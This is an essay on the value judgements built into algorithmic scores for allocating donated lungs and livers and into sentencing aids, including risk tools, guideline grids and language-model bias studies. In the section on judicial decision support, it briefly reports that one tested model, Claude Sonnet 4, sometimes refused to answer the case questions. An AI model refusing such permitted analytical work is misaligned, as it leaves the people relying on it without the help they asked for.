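| What earns points | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
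|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being hard to match, because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Efficiency (closeness to the donor's hospital) | 10 | 15 |

For each row, a patient gets a rating from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies each rating by the row's weight and adds the results. A patient's total changes with every donor because the distance changes. If two patients have the same total, the one who registered earlier ranks higher.

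The ratings contain value judgements too. Points for survival after a transplant rise in proportion to expected days of life, but points for urgency rise increasingly steeply as expected survival without a transplant falls. If *d* is the fraction of the coming year that a patient would on average lose without new lungs, the urgency rating is (25^*d* − 1)/24. Someone who would lose half the year gets only a sixth of the urgency points, while someone who would die at once gets all of them. The 25% weight given to urgency doesn't show how strongly this curve favours the very sickest.

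### Where the weights came from

OPTN began in 2020 with a prioritisation exercise that used the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare goals two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Researchers also carried out a revealed-preference analysis, which works backwards from the existing rules to the weights that would produce roughly the same ranking. But the exercise could record only the views of those who took part, and the analysis treated the old rules as evidence of what people wanted, even though OPTN was trying to improve on them.

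The committee responsible for lungs still had to decide how to balance urgency, later survival and efficiency, so it asked for simulations. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, used records of patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019 to compare six sets of weights with the old rules. In the simulation of the old rules, 435 patients died waiting. All six alternatives did better:

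| Weight on efficiency | Deaths with urgency and survival weighted equally | Deaths with urgency weighted twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The committee chose equal weights with 10% for efficiency because this gave the most transplants to the patients with the best prospects afterwards. Doubling the weight of urgency would have meant 29 fewer simulated deaths on the waiting list. The proportion of patients who had died two years after a transplant hardly differed between the two weightings (23.4% against 23.7%), and Valapour and colleagues lacked data on the longer survival that the committee hoped to gain. Whether the extra deaths were worth accepting was a judgement about values, and the committee made it publicly, unlike most designers of scores.

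*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the evidence since March 2023, reports that early results include more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival. Access also seems to have improved for women and short patients. Such comparisons can't fully separate the score's effect from that of other changes in transplant medicine over the same period.

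The simulation was wrong about patients with blood type O. They can normally accept organs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types compete for these organs because they suit nearly everyone. Valapour and colleagues predicted that the new score would raise type O patients' transplant rate from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93, but OPTN had to change the rules in September 2023 to improve their access, and the 2026 review still lists them as disadvantaged. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, wrote in a public comment that type O patients' transplant rate had fallen. He blamed the removal of a priority for patients with exactly the donor's blood type, which the simulation had underweighted.

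### The emergency change

The review also found that lungs were travelling further and that more of them were going to patients out of sequence, that is, not in the order the score produced. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN linked the rise in out-of-sequence allocation to the new score. On 20 November, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the change was meant to shorten journeys and reduce the number of hospitals at the top of each list, so that staff would find the order easier to follow. The monitoring plan treats 7 May 2026 as the revised score's start date.

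Suppose patient X's urgency rating is 0.10 higher than patient Y's, Y's efficiency rating is 0.20 higher than X's, and they are equal on everything else. For example, without new lungs, X might live an average of 138 days of the coming year and Y 183 days.

- Under the old weights, X gains 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points and Y gains 0.20 × 10 = 2.0, so X is ahead by 0.5.
- Under the new weights, X gains 0.10 × 23.61 ≈ 2.36 points and Y gains 0.20 × 15 = 3.0, so Y is ahead by about 0.64.

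X has lost the lungs to Y, although neither patient's health or hospital has changed. The order reverses for any such pair in which Y's lead on efficiency is between about 1.6 and 2.5 times X's lead on urgency. Two patients at the same hospital keep their order, because they are equally far from the donor and the new rule shrinks all their other points by the same proportion. Cutting the other weights in proportion preserved the committee's balance between urgency and later survival.

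The example holds the ratings fixed, but OPTN also changed the formulas that convert distance into a rating. Before the changes, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points. To make up the difference, the more distant patient used to need an urgency rating 0.05 higher and now needs one 0.38 higher. Raising the weight without changing the formulas would have widened the gap only to about 1.9 points, so most of the change doesn't show in the two columns of weights.

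OPTN's reason has some merit, because if staff pass over patients at the top of the list, the published weights no longer determine who gets the lungs, and nobody outside can tell what does. But OPTN could also address this by enforcing the existing order rather than making the list easier to follow. Several people who responded to OPTN's 2026 request for public comments, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. One said that out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen. Sinha argued that a measure that took six months to introduce can't have been an emergency. These claims come from patients and transplant staff with a stake in the outcome and are not official findings.

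The board's paper lists what OPTN will monitor but doesn't forecast how many more patients will die waiting. The 2022 simulation can't provide that forecast because it took the extra points only from urgency and survival and used the old distance formulas. Its 15% scenario produced nine more deaths than its 10% scenario, with overlapping ranges across the ten runs of each. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently, amends it or replaces it.

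### The British liver score

Since March 2018, the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to rank adults for many donated livers. According to the British Liver Trust, a computer estimates a patient's survival over the next five years with the liver on offer and without it, and the difference is the benefit. The patient with the highest score in the country gets the first offer. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury. If the donor died after their heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

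This score favours older patients, although a score based on life-years gained might be expected to favour the young. Researchers applied it to data on 1,808 people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, against 706 for those aged 25 to 49, even though the two groups had equally severe liver disease. The model predicted that the older patients would live only 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 for the younger ones. Predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger.

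Those last two figures are close because the calculation stops after five years, or 1,826 days. Suppose a woman of 30 would live two and a half years without a transplant and thirty with one, while a man of 65 would live one year without and twelve with. She would gain 27.5 years and he would gain 11. Within the first five years, however, she gains 2.5 and he gains 4, so he gets the liver. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. A longer horizon would correct the bias against younger patients but depend on less certain predictions.

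The score shifted livers towards older patients and away from younger ones, and evened out death rates on the waiting list across ages. Its effect on overall deaths is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied between 6% and 12%. Survival one year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly. The review also records that for eight days in 2019 an untested change to the system affected which patients appeared on the lists, and that in 2023 officials set the effect of one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

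### Need, utility or benefit

In 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme and asked patients what its goal should be. The British Liver Trust presented them with three options. Ranking by need gives priority to the sickest patients, ranking by utility to those who will live longest with the liver, and ranking by benefit to those who will gain the most life from it. Three hypothetical patients show how these goals differ.

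| Patient | Years alive in the next five without a transplant | Years with one | Gain | Comes first under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Need |
| Q | 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | Benefit |
| R | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 | Utility |

The Trust describes benefit as a mix of need and utility. Subtracting the years without a transplant from the years with one gives the two equal weight, which no fact about livers requires. If the formula subtracted twice the years without a transplant, to give need more weight, P would rank above Q, with a score of 3.1 to Q's 2.8.

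The measure of benefit also counts only whether a patient is alive. One contributor to the PSC Support statement had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible, and waited two years for a liver. In the statement, PSC Support asks for quality of life to be considered in deciding who gets the next liver. It also asks NHS Blood and Transplant to review how the score treats age, have independent experts check the algorithm, and publish the results of the consultation. The Trust told patients to expect a final report by summer 2025 and said that senior managers at NHS Blood and Transplant would make the decision. The history of the scheme in the *Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, lists corrections to the score but no change of goal.

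### Criteria first, then a procedure

If P, Q and R present a hard choice, further study of livers will not reveal the right goal. One response is to stop looking for the right criteria and focus on how people decide. The best-known version is Norman Daniels's "accountability for reasonableness", which requires decision-makers to rely only on relevant reasons and to decide in public. People must be able to appeal decisions, and someone must enforce these conditions.

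Anders Herlitz objects that a procedure alone can lead to terrible decisions. A committee could meet in public, hear appeals and still waste organs or favor men over women. Relying on criteria alone is also a problem, because a formula that ranks everything leaves the people affected with no say. Herlitz proposes using criteria such as health gained and priority for the worst off to rule out the bad options, and a fair procedure to choose among the rest.

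This division of labour works only if the criteria don't settle which of several options is best. In a hard choice, a small improvement to one option still doesn't settle this, so the public has a real choice to make. If the options were merely tied, any small improvement to one would make it the best, and the procedure would almost never be needed.

An extra criterion, such as time spent waiting, is a poor way to choose among the remaining patients, because it can break Basic Contraction Consistency, the condition that Herlitz also raised against Chang's remedy. Suppose X and Y are equally ill but X would live slightly longer after a transplant, so X has the better claim. Z is much sicker and would gain less time, and neither X nor Y compares clearly with Z. Y has waited longest, then Z, then X. Suppose also that the procedure drops anyone with a worse claim than someone else on the list,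 then chooses whoever has waited longest. Y is dropped because of X, and Z gets the organ because Z has waited longer than X. But if X leaves the list, Y is no longer dropped and gets the organ instead of Z, even though X wasn't going to get it. A deliberating body can avoid this by deciding how much weight to give urgency relative to survival, since that decision gives a consistent ranking of all three. The American score also avoids the problem, because it uses registration dates only to separate patients with identical totals.

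### Why doctors shouldn't each decide for themselves

If neither option is better, a transplant service might let each doctor choose. Herlitz shows by example that choices that are each permissible can together produce a worse result than other available choices would have. His example concerns health spending in general, but it applies easily to organ allocation.

Suppose two transplant centres each have one liver. The first could give a stable patient eight more years of life or a patient close to death four. The second could give a stable patient seven more years or a patient close to death four. Suppose both choices are hard, because rescuing someone close to death has a value that years of life don't measure. If the first centre rescues its dying patient and the second treats its stable one, the total is eleven years and one rescue. The reverse would give twelve years and one rescue.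 Neither doctor did anything wrong, but their choices together lost a year of life without achieving another rescue.

A common weight prevents this wasteful combination. If both centres add *b* years to the claim of anyone close to death, the first rescues its dying patient only if 4 + *b* is more than 8, so *b* must be above 4. The second treats its stable patient only if 7 is more than 4 + *b*, so *b* must be below 3. No value of *b* meets both conditions. If *b* is 3.5, for example, the first centre treats its stable patient and the second rescues its dying one.

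This is a strong argument for a fixed rule, and it doesn't assume that *b* has a true value. But it doesn't help to choose between a *b* of 2 and a *b* of 5. Most people who run a transplant service would accept adding up years in different people's lives, though someone who rejects this may also deny that twelve is better than eleven. People who run these services also have another reason to limit discretion. Herlitz points out that the less the criteria decide, the more doctors' prejudices can affect the choice. In Britain, both risks remain for livers that go to the nearest centre.

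The woman with the tumour of the larynx isn't competing with anyone for her treatment, and nobody has to add her choice to the next patient's. The case for a common weight therefore doesn't apply to either of them.

### Testing the two scores

Daniels's conditions are a reasonable test of whether patients can accept a common weight that goes against them. The American lung score of 2023 does well on this test. OPTN published the weights, explained them and invited comments before its board voted. Transplant hospitals can ask a review board to give an unusual patient more points, though this is not an appeal against the weights themselves. A contractor checks whether staff follow the ranking.

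The 2025 change does worse. The board gave a public and relevant reason for it, but people could comment only after the board had acted. The change's twelve-month limit partly makes up for that, provided the board is willing to reverse itself. Sinha suggested taking the points for efficiency only from the twenty that go to patients under 18, because fifteen would still put those patients ahead of adults. He may be wrong about that, but his proposal shows that the proportional cut was one of several options, and the board should have heard from people with other ideas before it acted.

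The British score has a clear published aim and is monitored regularly, but PSC Support says the weight of each variable isn't clear. If a patient is told that the liver went to whoever would gain the most life, but not that the calculation leaves out everything after five years, they haven't been given the reason for the decision.

### Asking people for weights

A public body can ask people how much each goal should count, but their answers may look more definite than their views are. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what happens when one person's priorities conflict. Researchers usually ask such a person to choose between two options, then fit a model to the difference in how strongly she favours them. Flanigan and Si instead total the evidence for each option separately, as *s*₁ and *s*₂. She is indifferent if both totals are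 low, and in conflict if they are close together and at least one is high.

Suppose the totals are 0.40 and 0.38 in one case and 0.03 and 0.01 in another. The difference is 0.02 both times, so the usual model can't distinguish a painful choice from a trivial one. The conflict can also remain after a small improvement, as in a hard choice. If 0.40 rises to 0.42, the two sides may still be too close for her to decide.

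Flanigan and Si found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of the 20 kidney-allocation interviews that Keswani and colleagues had conducted. That figure probably overstates how often people were undecided, because it counts hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. In computer simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. But each simulated person had a fixed set of true weights, so the simulations can't show what a researcher should do if a real person has none.

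Their other finding, which is more troubling for organ allocation, is that choices between two patients can't reveal priorities about the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a man cares almost entirely about sharing two organs equally between two groups, and very slightly about his own relatives, who belong to the first group. When he is asked who should get the first organ, he can't answer from his main priority, because it depends on who gets the second. He therefore follows his slight preference and chooses his relatives' group, and he does the same when asked about the second organ. A system that learns from his answers would give both organs to that group, which is almost the opposite of what he wants.

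OPTN partly avoided this by asking participants about goals, so they could say directly how much access for disadvantaged patients mattered. But they weighted a goal without seeing how patients with each blood type would fare, and the simulation that should have shown them was wrong about type O patients. People need to see the likely results for whole groups before they answer, and they need a chance to revise their answers once the real results are known.

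A survey could also produce a range of weights and leave the final choice to the board. Suppose the answers showed that a point of urgency should count for between 1.5 and 3 points of efficiency. The old lung weights put the ratio at 2.5 and the new ones at about 1.6, so both would fall within the range. The range wouldn't determine the ranking of X and Y, who change places when the ratio is 2, but it would if Y's lead on efficiency were five times X's lead on urgency, because Y would then rank higher at every ratio in the range. The board would then know which rankings the public's answers had left it to decide.

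### Drawing lots

A lottery would spare the board that decision. It gives each patient a chance, and those who lose aren't told that their lives counted for less. But a lottery among everyone on the list would often give an organ to someone who could have waited, or who would gain very little from it. It makes most sense when the criteria have already ruled out the weaker claims and the remaining choice is still hard.

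Even there, separate lotteries bring back the loss Herlitz describes. If the two liver centres each toss a coin, there is a one-in-four chance that the first rescues its dying patient while the second treats its stable one. They could avoid this by drawing lots once for the value of *b* and using that value everywhere. That would be fair in one sense, but a board that can discuss the value with patients has little reason to choose it by lot.

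The British liver scheme already contains a lottery. Some patients have conditions, known as variant syndromes, that don't fit the usual categories of liver disease and liver cancer. The scheme ranks these patients by time spent waiting instead of by predicted benefit. When a liver reaches the stage at which the scheme ranks non-emergency patients, a random draw gives this group a one-in-ten chance of being offered it first. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 491 of 4,910 livers went to the group through this draw.

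The draw means nobody has to say how many days of one patient's life are worth relief from another's unbearable itch. It doesn't remove the trade-off, because someone had to set the share at one in ten. In the full years since the scheme began, variant syndromes have accounted for between 5% and 10% of new adult registrations for a non-emergency transplant, so the share is roughly proportionate. If officials raised it to one in five, more people would escape years of misery and more would probably die of liver failure. They would owe both groups an explanation, as they would for a change in the score.

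## Choosing a sentence

Sending the burglar to prison takes nothing from the next offender, so a judge doesn't have to ration sentences as a transplant service rations organs. But while a doctor might settle a choice by asking the patient what he cares about most, a judge can't settle this one by asking the burglar, because the interests of the householder and the public count too.

### What a sentence is for

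In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2020 requires courts to consider five purposes when they sentence an adult. These purposes favour different sentences in the burglar's case.

| Purpose | Twelve months in prison | Community order with drug treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment he deserves | Marks the burglary as serious | A burden, but a lighter one |
| Deterrence | May put off others who hear of it | Probably less |
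| Protecting the public | Keeps him away for a time | Little at first, more if treatment works |
| Rehabilitation | Interrupts his recovery | His best chance |
| Reparation | Hard to make from a cell | He can work and repay the householder |

The Act sets no relative weights for these purposes. One reason is political, since people who disagree about why the state punishes can vote for the same list of purposes without agreeing on the weights. Another is that a single set of weights would have to apply to every offence, and reparation matters a great deal after a theft but makes little sense after a murder.

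The US Sentencing Commission faced this difficulty when it drafted guidelines for the federal courts in the 1980s. It had to decide whether punishment should give offenders what they deserve or control crime, which it called a "philosophical problem". Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, recounts that the commission assumed that sentences in proportion to blame would also help to control crime. That assumption fails for the burglar if he needs treatment outside prison to stop offending.

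When statutes don't settle conflicts between the purposes of sentencing, philosophers have two ways to do so. They can rank the purposes, for example by always putting desert before rehabilitation, or treat them all as means to one end, such as well-being. *Guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (2021), a paper on court software, considers both methods for conflicts between values such as accuracy and transparency, and finds them better in theory than in practice. Nobody has worked out a detailed ranking, and people who care only about well-being still disagree about what increases it. Both problems would also arise for the purposes of sentencing.

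Judges still decide such cases every day. Scharffs (2001), in *Adjudication and the problems of incommensurability*, takes this as evidence that people can reason about values with no common unit, and thinks that truly incomparable options are very rare. He may be right that they are rare, but the burglar's case could still be hard because the two sentences could be on a par.

### How much punishment a burglary deserves

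Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, distinguishes two requirements of desert. Ordinal proportionality requires harsher punishments for more serious crimes, so a thief should get less than a murderer. Cardinal proportionality concerns the actual level of punishment. A $10,000 fine for theft might be too harsh and a year in prison for murder too lenient, even though the murderer gets the heavier sentence.

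If a country halved all its sentences, their ranking by severity would stay the same. Ordinal proportionality therefore can't determine whether a burglary deserves three months or three years. Some philosophers have tried to fix the level by anchoring a scale of crimes to a scale of punishments, but they disagree about where to set the anchor points.

Limiting retributivism, a view associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris, holds that desert sets only a range of punishments that are neither too harsh nor too lenient, and that judges should choose within that range according to the other purposes of sentencing. Suppose a burglary of an empty house deserves anything from a demanding community order to eighteen months in prison. Both of the judge's options are then within the range. If rehabilitation were the only other purpose, the judge should impose the community order.

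So on this view, some choices that seem hard are easy. The burglar's case stays hard only if deterrence or protection still favours prison, or if desert still matters within the range because twelve months reflects the crime better. Software based on this view would also need exact limits, and its defenders offer only rough ones.

### Testing the burglar's sentence

Suppose that 40 in 100 burglars like this one stay off drugs for two years after a community order, and 25 in 100 after prison. The judge considers all five purposes and finds neither sentence better. The treatment service then improves, so that 44 in 100 stay off drugs after the order. If the judge still doesn't find the order better than prison, despite the gain in rehabilitation, the choice is hard by the small-improvement test.

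The improvement has to serve one purpose without setting back another. Taking a month off the prison term doesn't qualify, because it may help the burglar's recovery but also reduces his punishment. Before running the test, the judge should also look for a third option, such as a suspended prison term with treatment attached. If the law allows one that is better than both, the choice seemed hard only because it was badly framed.

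An approver should put the case to several judges separately. If half are sure that prison is better and half are sure that the order is, some of them may be wrong. If most say that neither is better, both before and after the improvement, that is better evidence of a hard choice.

### Where each kind of aid makes the trade

A risk assessment tool estimates only how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS, which many American courts use, compares up to 137 facts about a defendant with those of earlier offenders and returns a score from 1 to 10. Apart from the judgements involved in defining reoffending and setting thresholds, it doesn't weigh one purpose of sentencing against another. A judge may do that case by case when deciding how a score of 8 should affect the sentence, or a court may do it in advance by adopting a policy of prison for every high score.

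A guideline grid makes the trade in advance and in public. The federal Sentencing Table, as Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, describes it, crosses 43 levels of offence with six categories of criminal history. Each of its 258 cells holds a range of sentences, and a judge who went outside the range had to justify it. The table was once mandatory and is now advisory. A much smaller invented grid shows how such a table sets an exchange rate:

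| Offence | No record | Some convictions | Many convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Fine | Community order | 3 months |
| Burglary of an empty house | Community order | 12 months | 18 months |
| Burglary with people at home | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

The sentencing grid gives twelve months both to a man with some convictions who burgles an empty house and to a first offender who burgles a house with a family asleep upstairs. Whoever set these sentences decided that a few old convictions should count as much as the family's danger and fear. The grid has no row or column for a burglar's prospects in treatment, so they don't affect the sentence unless the judge departs from the grid.

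A system that proposes sentences from past cases takes its trade-offs from the judges who decided those cases, but it can combine their decisions into a policy that nobody chose as the right balance between punishment and recovery. Suppose the records contain 100 burglars like this one, of whom 60 went to prison for twelve months and 40 got community orders. A system that returns the most common sentence will propose prison every time. One that averages the months in prison will propose 7.2 months, which no judge imposed and which is long enough to interrupt treatment.

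Language models can make this step harder to see. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a system for Chinese cases in which one model picks out the facts that bear on the sentence and a larger model grades its work during training. To check the grader, the researchers had three legal experts rate the same work on 200 cases, and found reasonable agreement. This is evidence that the grader can recognise relevant facts, but not that the final system gives each fact the right weight. Accuracy tests couldn't show that either if they count a predicted sentence as correct when it matches what a court imposed.

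### Where courts use proposing systems

Malaysia has gone furthest in using algorithms to help choose sentences. In February 2020, courts in the states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a system that recommends sentences. According to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020), the aim was parity between sentences, and the system at first covered only drug possession and rape. Chee's *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* (2020) reports that the system drew on court records from 2014 to 2019 and that the magistrate reviewed its recommendations before passing sentence. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems, according to the University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice*.

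By April 2022, Malaysia's federal authorities were finishing a nationwide trial of AI in sentencing. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, thought the courts had started using the system too soon. A Sabah court had used it in sentencing his client. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) still treats the Malaysian tools as a leading example, during a national review of criminal justice there.

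Keeping sentences consistent with the records of 2014 to 2019 is a modest aim. It can stop one magistrate from being much harsher than another, but if the courts punished drug possession too severely in those years, the system will recommend the same severity to every magistrate.

Other courts are trying software that drafts documents. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave about half a dozen civil judges a tool called Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) also reports that Michigan's Supreme Court already uses it to review applications for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases. The Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal division. Officials wouldn't describe in detail how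 they will judge whether it is safe to use there, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

Unlike a tool that drafts rulings on civil motions, a tool that drafts sentencing orders would have to propose a prison term unless the judge supplied the sentence first. In England, the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants for analysing case material, researching the law and finding cases ready for trial. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* doesn't list sentencing among these tasks.

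### Thomsen's case for automated sentencing

Thomsen would reject the Malaysian method. He thinks existing courts punish too severely, so a system trained on their decisions would at best repeat their injustices more consistently. He wants people to program a theory of just sentencing by hand and publish the program. Judges would still decide questions such as whether there were mitigating circumstances, and prosecutors would still choose the charge. The software would only combine these inputs. Thomsen believes it can do this better than a person, because people faced with many factors rely on mental shortcuts and invent reasons afterwards.

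Thomsen argues that if software comes closer to the just sentence than judges do, we should use it unless some other reason weighs against it. Some people think that only a human may punish, but even if they are wrong, Thomsen's argument has a problem.

Thomsen considers two objections to the idea of a just sentence. The first is that ethics has no right answers. He replies that nobody could then show that using the software was wrong. The second is that we don't know which theory of punishment is true. He replies that judges have the same problem, and that software could combine the theories in proportion to our confidence in them. For example, if we give a 45% chance to a theory that recommends 30 days in prison, 30% to one that recommends 180, and 25% to one that recommends 135, the weighted average is about 101 days.

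Thomsen adds that this simple average assumes that every theory counts errors "linearly and equally", and that a proper model would have to drop the assumption. His point is more damaging than he makes it sound, because the average isn't even the right answer on that assumption. The best compromise depends on how bad it is to miss the just sentence:

- If the harm grows with the square of the error, the average of 101 days is best.
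- If it grows in direct proportion to the error, the best sentence is 135 days.
- If it grows in proportion, but each day too many is twice as bad as each day too few, the best sentence is 30 days.

In the last two cases, the sentence drops from 135 days to 30 once a day too many is about 1.22 times as bad as a day too few, even though the theories and our confidence in them stay the same. Someone has to choose this ratio, and many theories of punishment treat excess as the worse error.

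Averaging also works better for some sentences than for others. If we are equally confident in a theory that supports a community order for the burglar and one that supports twelve months in prison, the average is six months in prison. That would interrupt his treatment and still be only half the prison term that the second theory supports.

Neither of Thomsen's replies deals with a hard choice. A judge may be certain that ethics has right answers and that both desert and rehabilitation matter, and still find that neither sentence is better for this burglar. She isn't dividing her confidence between two theories, so she has nothing to average. Thomsen is still right that some sentences are clearly unjust, and that good software might avoid those more reliably than judges do.

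Thomsen is ultimately doubtful about using such software. Politicians often win votes by promising harsher punishment, and in some countries judges soften the resulting laws. If those politicians commissioned the software, it would be at least as harsh as the current law, and no judge could moderate it.

### Judges and language models under test

Research on judges supports part of Thomsen's case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites an experiment in which rigged dice influenced sentences for identical facts. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges versions of an invented case that varied in how strongly precedent supported the defendant and how likeable he was. Pruss reports that the defendant's personal characteristics predicted the judges' decisions better than precedent did, though the judges' written reasons mentioned only the law.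 The famous finding that judges are more lenient after a meal is less reliable, and Bracanović acknowledges that several researchers have challenged its methods.

Dice are irrelevant to every purpose of sentencing, so this experiment is evidence of error. Differences between judges' sentences in real cases are harder to interpret. They may come from prejudice, from facts missing from the records, or from judges resolving the same hard choice differently.

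Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with the language model GPT-4o. The model's decisions followed precedent and weren't affected by sympathy for the defendant, as had been the case with law students. Prompts designed to make it behave more like a judge didn't work. Posner and Saran call it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the rules as written. That seems an improvement in this experiment, because the task was a war-crimes appeal and a defendant's likeability doesn't strengthen his legal case. In sentencing, however, facts that might arouse a judge's sympathy, such as the burglar's remorse and his efforts to give up drugs, also bear on rehabilitation.

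*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on short case descriptions adapted from psychology experiments. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as a respected job, improves other judgements of a person. But they were more prone to the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think someone morally better because they have been wronged. Answers also varied between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. A court that replaced a judge with one of these models would exchange some biases for others, and might still give different sentences in two identical burglary cases. Newer models may do better on these measures.

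### What performing well would mean

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg asks what it would take to show that a sentencing algorithm performs better than a judge. Testing whether it passes the same sentences as the judge would penalize it for avoiding the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives an offender eight months because of a bias and would otherwise have given six. An algorithm that correctly proposes six months would fail the test.

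A better test is whether the algorithm's sentences are preferable under the best ethical theory of punishment. Philosophers disagree about which theory that is, and most of the candidates give little guidance on how many months a burglar should serve. Ryberg concludes that nobody yet has the criteria to compare algorithms with judges, except where the results are absurd, such as a life sentence for every tenth thief. The same problem arises when the system is only advisory, because if its recommendations change the sentences judges pass, someone still has to decide whether the new sentences are better.

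Ryberg hopes that more work on punishment will fill the gap. It could in many cases, but where a choice is truly hard, even a complete theory would leave both sentences open. An approver can still check that a system proposes only defensible sentences and treats matching cases alike, though the system's rate of agreement with past judges measures neither.

### How risk tools change what a sentence is about

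Pruss argues that even a tool that only predicts changes how courts think about punishment, because of the facts it uses. The Sentencing Commission allowed criminal history to affect a sentence but excluded characteristics such as age and race, which have little moral significance even if they help to predict crime. COMPAS uses a defendant's education, finances and family relationships. These facts can justify a heavier sentence only if the purpose of sentencing is to control crime, so a court that relies on them has in effect chosen that purpose.

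The burglar's addiction bears on his sentence in three ways. It makes him more likely to reoffend, which favours prison as a way to protect the public. It may make him less to blame, which favours a lighter sentence. It can also be treated, which favours the community order. A risk score includes only the first of these effects, so a judge who reads "high risk" may not notice that the addiction could also support a lighter sentence or the community order.

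Pruss also argues that risk tools assume legal formalism, the view that each case has one correct answer that a judge can find mechanically. This argument is less convincing, because a probability of rearrest isn't an interpretation of the law, and a judge can accept it while believing that the law leaves the sentence open. The argument works only if judges follow the scores closely, and Pruss recognises that field studies would have to establish whether they do. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores provided they were not the sole basis for a sentence. Pruss grants that judges considered the risk of reoffending long before these tools existed, so the change is one of degree.

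Bracanović defends risk tools by separating guilt from risk. He argues that a court must establish guilt from what this person did, but that any forecast, whether by a judge or a machine, relies on what similar people have done. That is a good reply to people who object to statistics as such. But his example is a prisoner applying for parole, and he says the danger of releasing the prisoner matters most there. This is plausible for someone who has already served part of his punishment. A judge who has yet to decide what the burglar deserves can't set desert aside in the same way.

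Sabera would keep predictions out of punishment altogether. She defends negative retributivism, which forbids punishing people more than they deserve, and holds that people deserve punishment only for their own acts. She would let governments use algorithms to find the causes of crime and design policies against it. Her argument is strong against adding months to a sentence because of a high risk score. It is weaker against a tool like Virginia's, which diverts low-risk offenders from prison, because nobody then serves more than they deserve. Such a tool may still lead to different sentences for two equally guilty people because one has a steadier job.

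### When like offenders get unlike sentences

Suppose a second man with the same record and addiction burgles an empty house in the next street. A different judge gives him the community order, while the first burglar goes to prison. If the choice was hard, neither judge made a mistake. But the man in prison can fairly ask why he is there and the other man isn't, and the only reason is that they had different judges.

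The loss that Herlitz describes in organ allocation can also occur in sentencing. Suppose the first burglar has a 50% chance of staying off drugs under the treatment order and the second has a 30% chance, while each has a 20% chance after prison. If the first goes to prison and the second to treatment, the expected number of recoveries is 0.5. Swapping their sentences would raise it to 0.7 with the same amount of punishment.

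Letting judges choose either sentence also makes prejudice harder to detect. A judge who dislikes a defendant can send him to prison and give respectable reasons, as Spamann and Klöhn's judges did. Nobody could detect this from one case, but a court could check over many cases whether Black and white burglars with matching records go to prison equally often. If they don't, the difficulty of the choice can't explain the gap.

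Sentencing by coin toss would remove prejudice and give each burglar the same chance of avoiding prison. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse denies that a virtuous person would settle a moral conflict this way, and *Guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* replies that making a choice sometimes matters more than how one makes it. That may be true in an emergency, but a judge who sent one burglar to prison and let another stay at home because of a coin toss would have no reason to give either of them.

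A common rule deals with all of these problems, but the argument for having a rule doesn't show which one to choose, as with the common weight for livers. If the rule is prison, the man in prison can be told that everyone in his position goes there and that a body entitled to decide chose this in public, which is a better answer than he would get without a rule. He can reply that the body might have chosen differently, but that is also true of the voting age.

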